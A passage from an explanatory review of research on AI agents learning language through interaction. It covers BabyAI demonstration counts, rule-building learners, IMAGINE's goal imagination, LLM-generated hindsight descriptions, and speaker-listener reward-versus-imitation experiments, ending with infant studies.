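| Go to the red ball, among grey boxes | 8.4–12.4 | 1.7–1.9 | 15.9–17.4 |
| Go to the red ball, among varied objects | 50–62 | 32–36 | 261–334 |
| Go to a named object in one room | 149–193 | 93–107 | 903–1,114 |
| Pick up an object, which the instruction may identify by position | 204–241 | not tested | 1,447–1,643 |
| Put one object next to another | 245–323 | not tested | 2,186–2,727 |
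| Go to a named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341–409 | not tested | 816–1,964 |

The first two tasks don't require any language, since the target is always the red ball. The third task took three times as many demonstrations as the second, probably in part because the agent had to use the instruction to tell which object was the target. On the hardest level, which combines everything, the agent succeeded only 77% of the time even with a million demonstrations.

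These numbers made human teachers impractical. If a person needed ten seconds for each demonstration, 170,000 demonstrations of going to a named object in one room would take about 470 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that training with people would need an improvement of "at least three orders of magnitude". Needing a thousand times fewer demonstrations would cut the time to about half an hour.

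None of the remedies they tried came close. The interactive method cut the number of demonstrations by a factor of four at best. Practicing first on an easier level roughly halved the number needed for the maze if the easier level involved named objects, but practicing walking through mazes with a single object didn't help at all. Two years later, in *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) made three small changes to the network, which cut the number of reinforcement learning attempts by up to a factor of three and raised success on the hardest level from 77% to 90.4%.

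On the easiest level, the learner needed only 1,500 to 2,100 demonstrations when they came from another trained network of the same design, compared with at least 8,400 from the bot. The researchers suggest that a network finds it easier to imitate one built like itself. If so, human demonstrations may also be harder to imitate. Learning might take less data if the teacher described whatever the learner had just done, because failed attempts would then teach some language too.

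All of these counts are for networks that began with random parameters and had to learn to see, steer and read at the same time. A language model trained on text would already have learned what a red ball is. The counts show how much training these methods need to teach a network even a tiny language from nothing, and they are a poor guide to how much training an assistant would need today.

### A learner that builds rules

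In another research tradition, the learner builds explicit rules for the language instead of using a neural network for it. *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions* (Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) reviews two such experiments. In one of them, from *Language Acquisition through Intention Reading and Pattern Finding* (Nevens, Doumen and colleagues, 2022), a tutor that speaks English and a learner that doesn't both look at a computer-generated picture of three to ten geometric objects. In the version Beuls and Van Eecke describe, the tutor asks a question about the picture, the learner tries to answer, and the tutor then gives the correct answer.

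Suppose the first question is "How many blocks are there?" and the answer is 4. The learner doesn't understand the question, but it can perform a set of basic operations, such as dividing a picture into objects, keeping only those of one kind, and counting. It searches for a sequence of operations that gives 4 for this picture, and might find

segment image → filter cube → count

The learner stores the whole question together with this sequence. Beuls and Van Eecke call guessing the meaning "intention reading". Later the tutor asks "How many spheres are there?", with the answer 3, and the learner finds the same sequence with "ball" in place of "cube". It compares the two question-sequence pairs, separates out what differs, and gets three rules. One connects "How many Xs are there?" to segment → filter X → count, and the other two connect "block" and "sphere" to their shapes. This step is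 "pattern finding". The learner can then understand the same kind of question about a new noun as soon as it knows the noun.

The first guess may well be wrong. If the picture also contained exactly four metal objects, counting those would give 4 too, and the learner might store "blocks" as meaning metal things. In a short paper on the same experiment, Nevens, Doumen and colleagues (2022) note that most of the candidate sequences don't represent the question's meaning adequately. The learner therefore gives each rule a score. When a rule helps produce a correct answer, its score rises and those of its competitors fall. When it leads to a wrong answer, its own score falls. A rule that equates "blocks" with metal things soon fails on a picture with a rubber block. The number of rules rises sharply at first, then falls as the general ones replace the others.

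The learner answered essentially every question correctly after about 25,000 exchanges, far fewer than the 149,000 or more demonstrations needed in BabyAI to learn to go to a named object. But the learner had an easier task, because it doesn't have to move and starts with concepts such as colours, materials and sizes, along with every operation it will need. Beuls and Van Eecke assume that it acquired the concepts earlier, in an experiment like the other one they review. In that experiment, ten agents invented names for objects over a million exchanges, an average of 200,000 per agent, although they were succeeding about 90% of the time after 10,000 each. The 25,000 exchanges therefore don't include the earlier learning of concepts or the designers' work in writing the operations.

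One advantage is that a person can read the rules. Someone who suspects that the learner has misunderstood "blocks" can look up the rule, whereas the XWORLD researchers had to infer from test scores and attention maps that their network was ignoring the nouns.

This approach is hard to scale up because real situations don't come with a short list of operations that is sure to contain the right meaning. *The Computational Learning of Construction Grammars* (2024), a review of research on learning such rules, calls realistic intention reading "probably too ambitious for the short term". It recommends using texts whose meanings people have already marked as an intermediate step. *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora* (2026) uses texts of that kind instead of a tutor.

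### How far the goals lay outside language

BabyAI and the XWORLD commands come closest to having non-linguistic goals, since the reward depends on where the learner goes and what it moves. But the goal is given in words. Unlike with the robot and its battery, someone who didn't hear the command couldn't tell whether an XWORLD learner that walked up to an apple had succeeded, because the teacher might have asked for the banana. The learner has no goal of its own that the teacher's language could help it reach. It learns to understand commands because the designers reward it for following them.

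In the talking games the reward is for speech. The learner in *Listen, Interact and Talk* earns only the teacher's approval for saying where the apple is, which the teacher already knows. Speech has slightly more purpose in the conversational game, where the learner asks for an object's name and uses it one or two steps later, but only to name the object to the teacher who supplied it. Similarly, neither agent needs the number that the tutor asks for in its questions about blocks and spheres.

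The Baidu results are therefore good evidence that a learner can acquire simple sentences by combining imitation with reward. They provide little evidence about whether needing help would be enough to make it speak. We can't tell from the failures of learners trained by reinforcement alone either, because they had no chance to imitate and would have had the same trouble finding words whatever the reward was for.

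### What templates leave out

Large counts of sentences can make these languages sound richer than they are. Baby Language has 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible instructions, and the grammar shows where they come from. To describe an object, an instruction chooses one of 2 articles, one of 6 colours or none, and one of 4 position phrases or none, which makes 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 descriptions for each of the 4 kinds of object. "Go to" works with all 280 of these, "pick up" with the 210 that aren't doors and "open" with the 70 that are. "Put … next to …" allows 210 × 280 = 58,800 combinations. That adds up to 59,360 simple instructions. An instruction can join two of them with "and", then join the result to another such group with "then" or "after", and the total is

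2 × (59,360 + 59,360²)² ≈ 2.48 × 10¹⁹

The language uses about 30 words and four kinds of action. A learner that follows the 59,360 simple instructions and understands the three connecting words has learned all of it.

The tests in XWORLD and the talking games changed which nouns appeared and which words went together, but never the sentence patterns. A learner that passes has shown that it can use a new noun in a familiar sentence pattern, which is a real achievement but a small part of knowing English. Each word the teachers use also has only one meaning, and the teachers never leave a sentence unfinished or refer back to something with "it" or "the other one". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the language in their game varies much less than natural language.

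A scripted teacher can also mark correct sentences as wrong. In *Listen, Interact and Talk*, a sentence counts as correct only if it exactly matches one of two forms, "X is on the east" or "on the east is X". Zhang and colleagues point out that the learner might produce a correct sentence that the teacher doesn't know. For example, a learner with a cherry to its east would lose a point for saying "there is a cherry on the east".

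## A partner who describes what the learner has just done

A learner that walks to the banana instead of the apple can still learn some language if its partner says "you went to the banana". The systems LE2 (2019) and IMAGINE (2020) learn all their language from remarks like this. Their partner gives no commands or rewards, and the learner chooses its own goals from the sentences it has heard. Researchers call agents autotelic if they set their own goals and learn from their own signals of success.

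### An arm, two sticks and 51 sentences

Lair, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning*, built LE2, a learner that controls a simulated robot arm. The arm has a gripper and can reach two sticks, each of which can pick up one of two other objects. After each attempt, a program compares the outcome with a list of 51 sentences, such as "Grasp the magnetic stick", and gives the learner every sentence that is true. The learner starts with no goals. It can aim for an outcome only after it has achieved that outcome once, usually by accident, and received the sentence describing it.

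Accidents favour easy goals like moving the hand to the right. To get past these, LE2 prefers goals that tend to bring descriptions it has seldom heard. The value of aiming at goal g is

value(g) = Σ_i p(i | g) / n_i

where p(i | g) is the chance of hearing sentence i when aiming at g, and n_i is how often the learner has heard it so far. Suppose that trying to grasp the magnet leads to "Shift the magnet higher" one time in five, and that the learner has heard this sentence ten times. It adds 0.2 / 10 = 0.02 to the value of that goal. Moving the hand to the right may work every time, but if the learner has heard about it 1,000 times, that sentence adds only 0.001.

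The learner also has to judge for itself whether it has reached a goal. It trains a reward function on the partner's descriptions to predict whether a sentence is true of an outcome. For comparison, Lair and colleagues gave another agent correct checks of whether it had reached each goal, and it mastered up to 98% of the goals. The agent with the learned reward function learned the easier half of the goals as quickly, then fell behind, but eventually mastered nearly all of them.

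LE2 starts out with some information about which words are alike, so it isn't a pure case of learning a language from a partner. This information comes from a model already trained on text, which supplies a list of numbers for each word. LE2 represents a sentence by averaging the lists for its words.

### One round with IMAGINE

IMAGINE starts with no such information. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, put it in a flat world called Playground, where each scene has three objects of 32 possible types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. The learner can move, grasp things, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. Its partner is again a program. A round might go like this:

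1. The learner picks a goal sentence, say "grow red cat", and passes it to the partner.
2. The partner sets up a scene with a red cat, some water and a random third object.
3. The learner acts. Suppose it picks up the cat and never touches the water.
4. The partner gives every sentence it has that fits the outcome, including "you grasp red cat" and "you grasp any red thing". The learner drops the "you" and adds the rest to its list of goals.
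5. The learner stores these sentences as true of this outcome. It stores the other sentences it knows, such as "grow red cat", as false. From time to time it trains its reward function on these examples.
6. It trains its policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward function as judge. It can replay the round as if the goal had been "grasp red cat", which turns a failure into a success. This is called hindsight replay.

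The policy is goal-conditioned, meaning it takes both the goal sentence and the state of the world as input, so one policy can serve every goal.

The reward function judges each object separately:

r_i = N(α_g ⊙ x_i)

Here x_i is a list of numbers describing object i and the learner's body, and α_g is a list of weights between 0 and 1 that a network computes from the sentence. The symbol ⊙ means "multiply the two lists entry by entry", and N is a network that turns the result into a score. The sentence counts as true if any object scores above 0.5. Because N is the same for all objects, what it learns about "red" from a cat also applies to a chair.

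Step 5 depends on the partner never leaving anything out. A real parent might say "you picked up the cat" when the cat is red, and IMAGINE would then treat the cat as not red.

This arrangement meets only some of the conditions that Gauthier and Mordatch set for a parent and child. The partner's language is fixed, nobody grades the learner's sentences, and the learner gets help by naming a goal, since the partner supplies the objects. But the learner doesn't have to find the right words for a request, because it only gives the partner the sentence it has already chosen as its goal. Its goals also come from language, whereas the robot in the hallway needed a battery before it knew any words.

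### Inventing a goal by swapping words

IMAGINE can also set itself goals that the partner has never mentioned. It looks for pairs of known sentences that differ by one word, and treats the two differing words as interchangeable. Suppose it has heard these three:

- grasp red lion
- grow red lion
- grasp green tree

The first two sentences differ only in "grasp" and "grow", so the learner may swap these words in any sentence. Replacing "grasp" with "grow" in the third sentence gives "grow green tree", a new and achievable goal.

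The rule ignores meaning. If the learner has also heard "grasp red lamp", it will produce "grow red lamp", which is impossible because lamps don't grow. It treats "any" and "red" as interchangeable after hearing "grasp any lion" and "grasp red lion", so it turns "grasp any blue thing" into "grasp red blue thing". Once the learner has heard everything the partner will say, the rule produces 136 new sentences, of which only 56 describe something that can happen in Playground.

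The learner can still practise these goals without help, because its reward function may recognise an outcome that nobody has described. If it has learned to recognise trees and to tell when a lion has grown, it can probably tell when a tree has grown.

### What imagination adds

Playground has 256 achievable goals, and the partner never mentions 64 of them. Colas and colleagues tested the trained learner on these 64, giving it 30 attempts at each. On goals that the partner did describe, the learner succeeded 95% of the time in new scenes. On the other 64, it succeeded 76% of the time if it had invented goals during training, and 51% if it had not.

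The 64 goals differ a lot in difficulty, as the learner's performance before it started inventing goals shows:

| What is new in the sentence | Example | Number of goals | Success before inventing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour with a particular object | grasp red tree | 4 | Excellent |
| "Grasp" with "animal" | grasp any animal | 4 | Excellent |
| "Grasp" with "fly" | grasp blue fly | 4 | Excellent |
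| "Grow" with a plant | grow green tree | 44 | Half at best |
| The word "flower" | grow any flower | 8 | Fails |

Plants are hard to grow because they need water, while animals grow with either water or food. A learner that has only grown animals is equally likely to bring a plant water or food. Suppose it always succeeded at the 12 easy goals, succeeded half the time at the 44 plant goals, and never succeeded with "flower". It would average 34 out of 64, or 53%, close to the measured 51%.

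When the learner starts setting itself goals like "grow green tree", its reward function gives a reward only if the tree gets bigger. Food never makes the tree bigger, so the policy gradually shifts to water. The learner therefore corrects a mistake about plants with no new information from its partner. Most of the gain from 51% to 76% must come from this one correction, since the 12 easy goals leave little room for improvement and the word-swapping rule can't produce "flower", a word the learner has never heard.

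Colas and colleagues measured exploration by counting how often, over 600 attempts, the learner did something that would look deliberate to a person. Learners that invented goals did more of the things described in the 64 test sentences, and no fewer of the things the partner described. They also took food and water to furniture more often, which the paper compares to a child trying to feed a doll. This increase follows almost directly from the word-swapping rule, since a learner that sets itself the goal "grow any lamp" will take water to lamps. It disappeared when the researchers removed the impossible goals.

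### Taking the system apart

Test scores still improved significantly when the learner kept only half of its invented goals. Scores on plant goals it had not invented rose about as much as scores on those it had, so practice on some plant goals carries over to the rest. Inventing strings of random words instead of goals did not improve test scores significantly. Neither did adding a random string to the usual invented goals for every useless sentence among them, so nonsense can cancel the benefit of the good goals. A perfect inventor, which produced all the test goals and nothing else, did no better than the word-swapping rule. The learner can therefore tolerate the 80 useless sentences that the rule produces, but not many more.

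The network design mattered more than anything else. When the policy processed the scene as a whole instead of handling each object separately, it succeeded at only 15% of the test goals with imagination and 17% without. Much of the learner's ability to generalise therefore comes from assumptions that the designers built in, as with XWORLD's shared word lists. The learner also does not have to learn visual perception, because it receives each object's type, colour, size and position as numbers.

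The partner doesn't have to be there all the time. A learner that invented goals and had a partner for a random 10% of attempts did as well as one that didn't invent goals but always had a partner. When the partner was present for only the first 10% of attempts, the learner that invented goals did significantly better than the one that always had a partner. Frequent descriptions at the start apparently help more than the same number spread out. That would suit human partners, who could teach for a while and then leave.

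### Description or instruction

Colas and colleagues chose description partly because they think it is closer to how parents teach language. They cite research on infants suggesting that parents mostly describe things and rarely give a command and then a reward. They also argue that someone who doesn't know what a robot can do will find it hard to write sensible commands for it, but can easily say what it has just done. The person also doesn't have to score every attempt, since the learner builds its own reward function.

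The practical argument seems stronger than the comparison with parents. A partner that lists every true sentence after every attempt, using the same templates, is not much like a parent. Parents also direct their children. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, by Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), describes a study in which a tutor kept children working on a pyramid of blocks when they might have preferred to do something else. IMAGINE's partner can influence the learner by choosing what to mention, but it cannot ask the learner to pursue a particular goal.

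Sigaud and colleagues, who include some of IMAGINE's designers, checked the system against a list of things that children and their tutors do. They credit it with choosing its own goals and responding to what a partner says. Their main criticisms are that it learns simplified, pattern-based sentences and so isn't fully proficient in language, and that nobody has shown that it can take instructions from its partner. The tests come close to this, since they give the policy a sentence and check whether it does what the sentence says. The learner also has no model of what its tutor knows or wants, and it can't ask a question or say it hasn't understood.

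They also point out that infants pursue goals before they can talk, while all of IMAGINE's goals are sentences. DECSTR, a later agent that stacks blocks, starts with built-in relations such as "close to" and "above", learns to bring them about, and only then connects them with a partner's descriptions. Another agent, GANGSTR, used no language but had a tutor that sometimes proposed goals slightly beyond what the agent could already do. It learned better when the tutor proposed a moderate share of its goals than when the tutor proposed none or all of them. If this carries over to language, the best partner would mostly describe what the learner has done and occasionally make a request.

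### Language models as the describer

A scripted partner can describe only what its programmer thought of. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) replaced the script with ChatGPT, which read a record of an agent's actions in a text-only kitchen and listed up to ten things the agent had achieved. Across 10,000 attempts, ChatGPT produced about 9,000 different descriptions, including "waste food". It also judged whether the agent had reached its goals, with a 9% error rate for both successes and failures. Each run cost about $240. The agent stored each description with the actions that had led to it and replayed those actions when the description came up again, without learning any English.

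*Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar loop to train a real policy in the game Craftax. A language model reads what the agent did and writes instructions that those actions would have satisfied, and the agent later draws its goals from these instructions. The agent learned faster and completed more instructions than agents trained with rival methods. The language model sometimes made mistakes in its descriptions, so the researchers added instructions produced by fixed rules. This agent also began with a sentence encoder already trained on text.

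*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) deals with the problem of useless goals. The IMAGINE paper had suggested that a learner could concentrate on invented goals where it was making progress. *MAGELLAN* trained a small language model to predict its own progress in a text version of Playground where 80% of the goals were impossible. Among the methods that didn't rely on an expert to group the goals, only *MAGELLAN* reached 90% success in every category. However, it has no partner to describe what the learner has done, and the environment signals whether a goal has been reached.

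The most recent work trains robots on descriptions of their failed attempts. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, started with robots that could follow some instructions in everyday language but failed at new ones. From video of a failed attempt, a model that interprets video generates an instruction that the robot did carry out, and the robot trains on both that instruction and the original command. In simulation, this method needed about a fifth as many attempts to match the final performance of ordinary reinforcement learning. On a real arm told to put a green container in a bowl, success rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for the ordinary method.

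The describer in this system can reply "Nothing" if the robot never touched an object, and "unsure" if it can't tell whether an attempt succeeded. Removing either option made learning less efficient. IMAGINE's scripted partner needed neither option because it was always right.

Xu and colleagues also ran a control that IMAGINE lacked. They kept the robot's attempts and rewards the same but shuffled the descriptions so that each went with the wrong attempts. Success at closing a microwave fell from 94% to 0%, so the descriptions had to match the behaviour, and extra reward alone would not have been enough. The real robot at first often picked up a roll of tape whatever the command was. If the command was to move the green container, ordinary training treats this only as a failure, while a description like "pick up the tape" connects the word "tape" with the right object.

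## A child who speaks and a caregiver who listens

A child who asks for "applesauce" and gets applesauce has a reason to use the word again. *Language Learning from Communicative Goals and Linguistic Input* (Zhu, Bisk and Neubig, 2022) simulates this kind of learning. The learner speaks first, and the listener has to work out what the learner meant. In the Baidu talking games, by contrast, the teachers knew the right sentence in advance and marked the learner against it. The listener can provide both communicative reward and linguistic input, and Zhu and colleagues wanted to know what each contributes.

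### A listener that can decline

The speaker, which plays the child, sees one photograph from MS COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions. The listener, which plays the caregiver, sees the same photograph and two others, in shuffled order. The speaker begins with a trained image-recognition network, but the network that produces its sentences starts out random, so its first utterances are strings of unrelated words. The listener learned English from the captions before the game began.

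Suppose the target shows an orange dog on a sofa, and the other pictures show a white dog and a black cat. The speaker says "dog orange". The listener measures how well these words fit each picture and turns the results into probabilities, perhaps 0.70 for the orange dog, 0.25 for the white dog and 0.05 for the cat. The listener's confidence is the highest probability, here 0.70.

What the listener does next depends on how the probability of the most likely picture compares with two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂. Below θ₁, the listener neither picks a picture nor says anything. Between θ₁ and θ₂, it picks the most likely picture and supplies a correct caption for it, such as "an orange dog on a sofa". Above θ₂, it picks the picture but gives no caption, because the speaker was already clear. In the main experiments, θ₁ was 0.4 and θ₂ was 0.9. The highest of three probabilities is always at least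 1/3, so with θ₁ at 0.4 the listener responds to fairly slight hints.

The speaker earns 1 if the listener picks the target, −1 if it picks another picture, and a small penalty w if it declines. A listener that guessed at random would bring an average reward of

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3

If declining cost more than that, say 0.5, a speaker with no idea how to describe a picture would do better to provoke a random guess than to leave the listener unsure. It might learn to say "pizza" about everything, if "pizza" made the listener commit itself. The penalty therefore has to be milder than −1/3. With w at −0.1, an utterance that makes the listener choose, and choose correctly with probability p, is better than one it declines when

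p − (1 − p) > −0.1

which means that p must be above 0.45. With w at exactly −1/3, p would only have to be above 1/3, and any improvement on chance would be worth a try.

### Captions for the wrong picture

Training maximizes a mixture of two objectives:

O = λ · O_reward + (1 − λ) · O_imitation

O_reward is the average reward. O_imitation is the average log-probability that the speaker assigns to the listener's caption, given the speaker's own picture. The objective is only reward when λ is 1 and only imitation when λ is 0. Zhu and colleagues optimized the reward with PPO, a relative of REINFORCE that limits how far a single update can change the policy.

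The best mixture had a λ of 0.01. Reward may still have mattered substantially, because the two terms have different scales. If the speaker gives each word of a ten-word caption a probability of 0.1, the caption's log-probability is about −23, while the reward stays between −1 and 1.

The listener isn't told which picture is the target, so its caption describes the picture it picked. If the listener took "dog orange" to mean the white dog, the speaker would hear "a white dog on the grass" while looking at an orange dog, and would train itself to describe the orange dog that way. While the speaker is still babbling, about two captions in three will describe the wrong picture.

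Imitation can probably still get started, because the wrong captions describe random pictures and don't agree with each other. In 300 rounds with a dog as the target, about 100 captions would describe the dog and the other 200 would be about kitchens, trains, tennis and so on, so "dog" would stand out. As the speaker improves, the listener understands it more often, and more of the captions describe the target.

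### What reward and imitation contribute

When the speaker was trained only by imitation, the listener's accuracy in picking the right picture levelled off at about 60%, compared with 33% by chance. With both imitation and reward, accuracy reached 87%. Reward alone gave somewhat lower accuracy than the combination, but much higher accuracy than imitation alone. In a harder version, where the other two pictures resembled the target, accuracy reached 59% with imitation alone and 74% with reward, whether or not the speaker also imitated.

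Imitation mostly made learning faster. The speaker trained by reward alone took about 400,000 training steps before its accuracy began to climb steeply, while the speaker trained with both reward and imitation improved from the start.

It is perhaps more surprising that reward alone worked at all, since it failed completely in the Baidu talking games. It probably worked here because Zhu's listener doesn't need a correct sentence and responds to any words that make one picture a better match than the others. A speaker that happens to include "dog" in a jumble of words is more likely to succeed, so the reward starts to separate useful words from useless ones long before the speaker can form a sentence.

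The speaker trained by reward alone didn't learn to form sentences, however. Zhu and colleagues measured fluency by comparing two estimates of how probable an utterance is:

fluency = (ln p_M − ln p_U) / number of words

Here p_M comes from GPT-2, a 2019 language model that Zhu and colleagues trained further on the captions, and p_U comes from word frequencies alone. A score of 0 means that the words are no more probable in their order than their frequencies would suggest. With both signals, fluency rose from −0.5 to 1.25, so on average GPT-2 gave each word about 3.5 times the probability that its frequency would suggest. With imitation alone, fluency reached 0.75. With reward alone, it fell from 0.4 to −0.4. Zhu and colleagues think this happened because the speaker's vocabulary shrank to a few words that worked.

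They conclude that communicative goals do the most to make speakers convey accurate information, and that imitation speeds up learning. The accuracy figures somewhat unfairly favour the reward-trained speakers, because the test uses the same kind of judgement they were trained on, while the imitating speaker got no feedback on whether its captions helped anyone choose. People, or a second listener trained separately, would be fairer judges. The fluency scores also suggest that a speaker can satisfy this listener with wording that an English speaker would find odd, so keeping the listener's language fixed does not by itself stop the speaker's language from drifting.

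### How demanding the caregiver is

Zhu and colleagues also tried dozens of combinations of the two thresholds with the speaker that received both signals. With θ₂ at 0.9, raising θ₁ from 0.4 to 0.45 cut accuracy from 87% to 33%, which is chance. No speaker exceeded 54% accuracy when θ₁ was 0.6 or more.

A listener with a high θ₁ ignores nearly everything a beginner says. The beginner then gets the same small penalty whatever it says, and no captions, so it has nothing to learn from. This explains why learning fails with a very demanding listener, but it doesn't explain all the failures. With θ₁ at 0.45, learning succeeded at every θ₂ from 0.55 to 0.85 but failed at 0.9, even though raising θ₂ only makes the listener give more captions. With θ₁ at 0.4, learning failed when θ₂ was 0.5 or 0.55 but succeeded at lower and higher values. These isolated failures look like chance variation between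 runs, and only one score is reported for each combination.

So the result is better evidence that this training method is fragile than that small differences in parents' habits matter. It does suggest that a simulated caregiver should respond generously to early attempts. Researchers were still comparing kinds of caregiver response in 2026, when *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* used small language models as the children.

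### Reward without a listener

In an earlier paper, *Modeling the Interaction Between Perception-Based and Production-Based Learning*, Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2021) found that the order of the two signals can also matter. They trained a similar network on 8,000 clip-art scenes of two children, Jenny and Mike, with six captions per scene. In the imitation phase, the network learned to reproduce the captions. In the reward phase, it produced its own sentences and was rewarded by BLEU score, which measures how many words and short phrases a sentence shares with the captions. There was no listener, so the score stood in for a caregiver's reaction, which could be anything from a puzzled face to a quick, appropriate response.

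Nikolaus and Fourtassi then tested the network much as psychologists test toddlers. They gave it a picture with one true and one false sentence, and checked which sentence it assigned a higher probability. Every pair of sentences also appeared with a second picture that made the other sentence true, so a network that didn't use the pictures would score 50%.

| Training | Average over all tests | Telling Jenny from Mike | Verbs |
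|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 74% | 87% | 55% |
| Imitation and reward from the start | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| Imitation first, then reward only | 78% | 79% | 77% |
| Imitation first, then both | 79% | 87% | 73% |

Reward helped most with verbs, which the network had hardly learned from imitation. But it helped only a network that could already produce some language. Alternating between imitation and reward from the start left the network at chance, however often it switched. A first phase of imitation on 5% of the scenes, about 400, was enough for learning to start, although more imitation worked better.

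Zhu's speaker, in contrast, learned well from both signals at once. One possible reason for the difference is that a BLEU score is never negative, so plain REINFORCE may make early babble more likely to recur, whereas Zhu's speaker loses a point whenever the listener picks the wrong picture.

The drop from 87% to 79% in telling Jenny from Mike shows how training on reward alone can narrow a language. Once imitation stopped, the network's sentences became shorter and usually mentioned only one child, increasingly Jenny. The network then got less feedback about the difference between the two and partly unlearned it. One imitation update for every ten reward updates prevented this.

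A BLEU score also gives the learner far more information than a caregiver's puzzled face, because it compares the sentence with six reference sentences. Nikolaus and Fourtassi acknowledge that this feedback is ideal, while real feedback is noisy. Zhu's listener is a more realistic caregiver in this respect because it can misunderstand.

### Calling many things a horse

Toddlers often use a word for things that adults call something else, which psychologists call overextension. Zhu and colleagues looked at which pictures the speaker trained with both signals applied several nouns to. It had extended most of them to similar-looking things. It applied "court" to things of a similar colour, "horse", "giraffe" and "kite" to things of a similar shape, and "couch" and "pizza" to things with a similar texture. Speakers trained only by imitation seldom did this.

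Overextending a word loses the speaker little reward in this game. Suppose the speaker calls a zebra a "horse", and 3% of all pictures would fit "horse" at least as well. The chance that neither of the two random distractors is such a picture is 0.97², or about 94%. In nearly all the remaining rounds, the listener has to choose between two equally good candidates, for an average reward of 0. The speaker therefore earns about 0.94 per zebra with the wrong word, and learning "zebra" would add only 0.06. The speaker in the 2016 photograph game that used "dolphin" for a patch of sea was in a similar position.

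Zhu and colleagues suggest three other contributing causes: the listener has the same image-recognition network as the speaker, so the same things look alike to both; the speaker hears too few correct captions; and the listener is good at interpreting imprecise words. They also compare the speaker with toddlers, and cite a 1980 study by Rescorla as finding that overextension accounts for 40% of the words children use between 18 and 30 months. They take the resemblance as a sign that their game may be a good model of how children learn.

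The comparison is suggestive but weak, because it covers only a few nouns and includes no rate for the speaker to compare with the 40%. Toddlers may also use words too broadly for reasons that have no counterpart in the game. The simulation does show that pressure to be understood can produce this kind of error even when the speaker isn't confused about what things are, as long as the listener rarely needs a more exact word.

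### A speaker that predicts its listener

If overextension comes from easy rounds, harder rounds should require more exact language. Andy Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, with a speaker limited to 200 words. In some games they chose distractors that looked like the target or had similar captions.

They also gave the speaker a model of its listener. The model only predicts which picture the listener will pick, so it is much narrower than what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others know, want or believe. It builds on *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind* (Zhu, Neubig and Bisk, 2021), in which a speaker quickly learned to imitate an unfamiliar listener's behaviour.

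The speaker first generates several candidate utterances. A second network inside it, the internal listener, estimates how strongly the real listener would connect each one with the target. The speaker then gives each utterance u the score

score(u) = P_internal(target | u)^w · P_speaker(u)

and says the one with the highest score. The weight w here has nothing to do with the penalty for declining. Suppose the speaker gives "a dog on a sofa" a probability of 0.02 and "an orange dog" a probability of 0.01, while the internal listener gives them 0.4 and 0.9. With w at 0, the speaker says "a dog on a sofa". With w at 1, the scores are 0.008 and 0.009, so it says "an orange dog". The researchers also tried a weight of 1,000, which lets the internal listener decide almost everything.

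The internal listener begins untrained and learns by comparing its predictions with the real listener's choices. Its early predictions are little better than noise, so the researchers raised w gradually from 0. They also made the speaker sometimes say a random candidate, less often as training went on, so that it would keep trying new things.

For comparison, they trained other speakers with a copy of the real listener in place of the learned one:

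| Speaker | Accuracy, random distractors | Fluency, random distractors | Accuracy, similar distractors | Fluency, similar distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internal listener | 81% | 1.50 | 81% | 1.87 |
| Internal listener with weight 0 | 85% | 1.73 | 83% | 1.99 |
| Internal listener with weight 1,000 | 88% | 2.07 | 88% | 2.23 |
| Copy of the real listener with weight 1,000 | 89% | 1.91 | 87% | 2.26 |

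The column headings refer to the distractors used in training. Captions written by people scored 92% for accuracy and 2.52 for fluency.

With random distractors, accuracy rose from 81% to 88%, but four of those seven points remained when the speaker ignored its internal listener. Those four points may come from saying the most probable of several candidates instead of the first one generated. With similar distractors, most of the gain depended on the internal listener. A learned internal listener was about as useful as a copy of the real one, and at high weight it predicted the real listener's choice around 90% of the time. The speaker can therefore learn enough from its partner's choices without access to its partner's workings.

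Training with similar distractors made the speaker's language more fluent but didn't reliably improve accuracy. For speakers without an internal listener, fluency rose by 25% to 46%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and utterances grew from about nine words to about ten. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 86%, compared with 81% for random distractors. For a picture of a baseball game, the basic speaker produced "A baseball player holding a holding umbrella", while one trained with similar distractors produced "A baseball player holding a bat on a field". When the other two pictures show a kitchen and a train, "baseball player" is enough to identify the right picture, so the speaker isn't penalized for mentioning an umbrella.

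Even the best of these speakers learned little English. On a scale from 0 to 1, their nouns scored about 0.5 for matching those in human captions, and their adjectives scored about 0.2. Models trained on large collections of text and pictures now describe such photographs fluently without playing any game. The experiments are still useful for comparing learning signals when a speaker starts with no language.

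### Live speakers and recordings

Zhu and colleagues motivate their game partly with the claim that very young children don't learn language just by observing, such as by watching television. They cite, among other studies, *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003). Between six and twelve months of age, infants become much worse at hearing differences between speech sounds that their own language doesn't use. Kuhl and colleagues wanted to know whether a little exposure to a foreign language could reverse this.

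Researchers brought nine-month-old American infants to a laboratory for twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks. Native Mandarin speakers read to the infants and played with them, making eye contact and using their names. A control group had the same sessions in English. The researchers tested whether the infants noticed a switch between two Mandarin consonants that English lacks by watching for a head turn. The infants had learned to turn their heads when a repeated sound changed, because a mechanical toy would then start moving.

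On a measure where 50% is chance, the infants who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7% and the English control group scored 56.7%. After five hours of Mandarin, the Mandarin group did about as well as infants raised in Taiwan. In a second experiment, other infants got the same Mandarin speakers and materials from a DVD, with or without the picture. They did no better than the English control group, although they heard 50% more syllables than the infants with live speakers.

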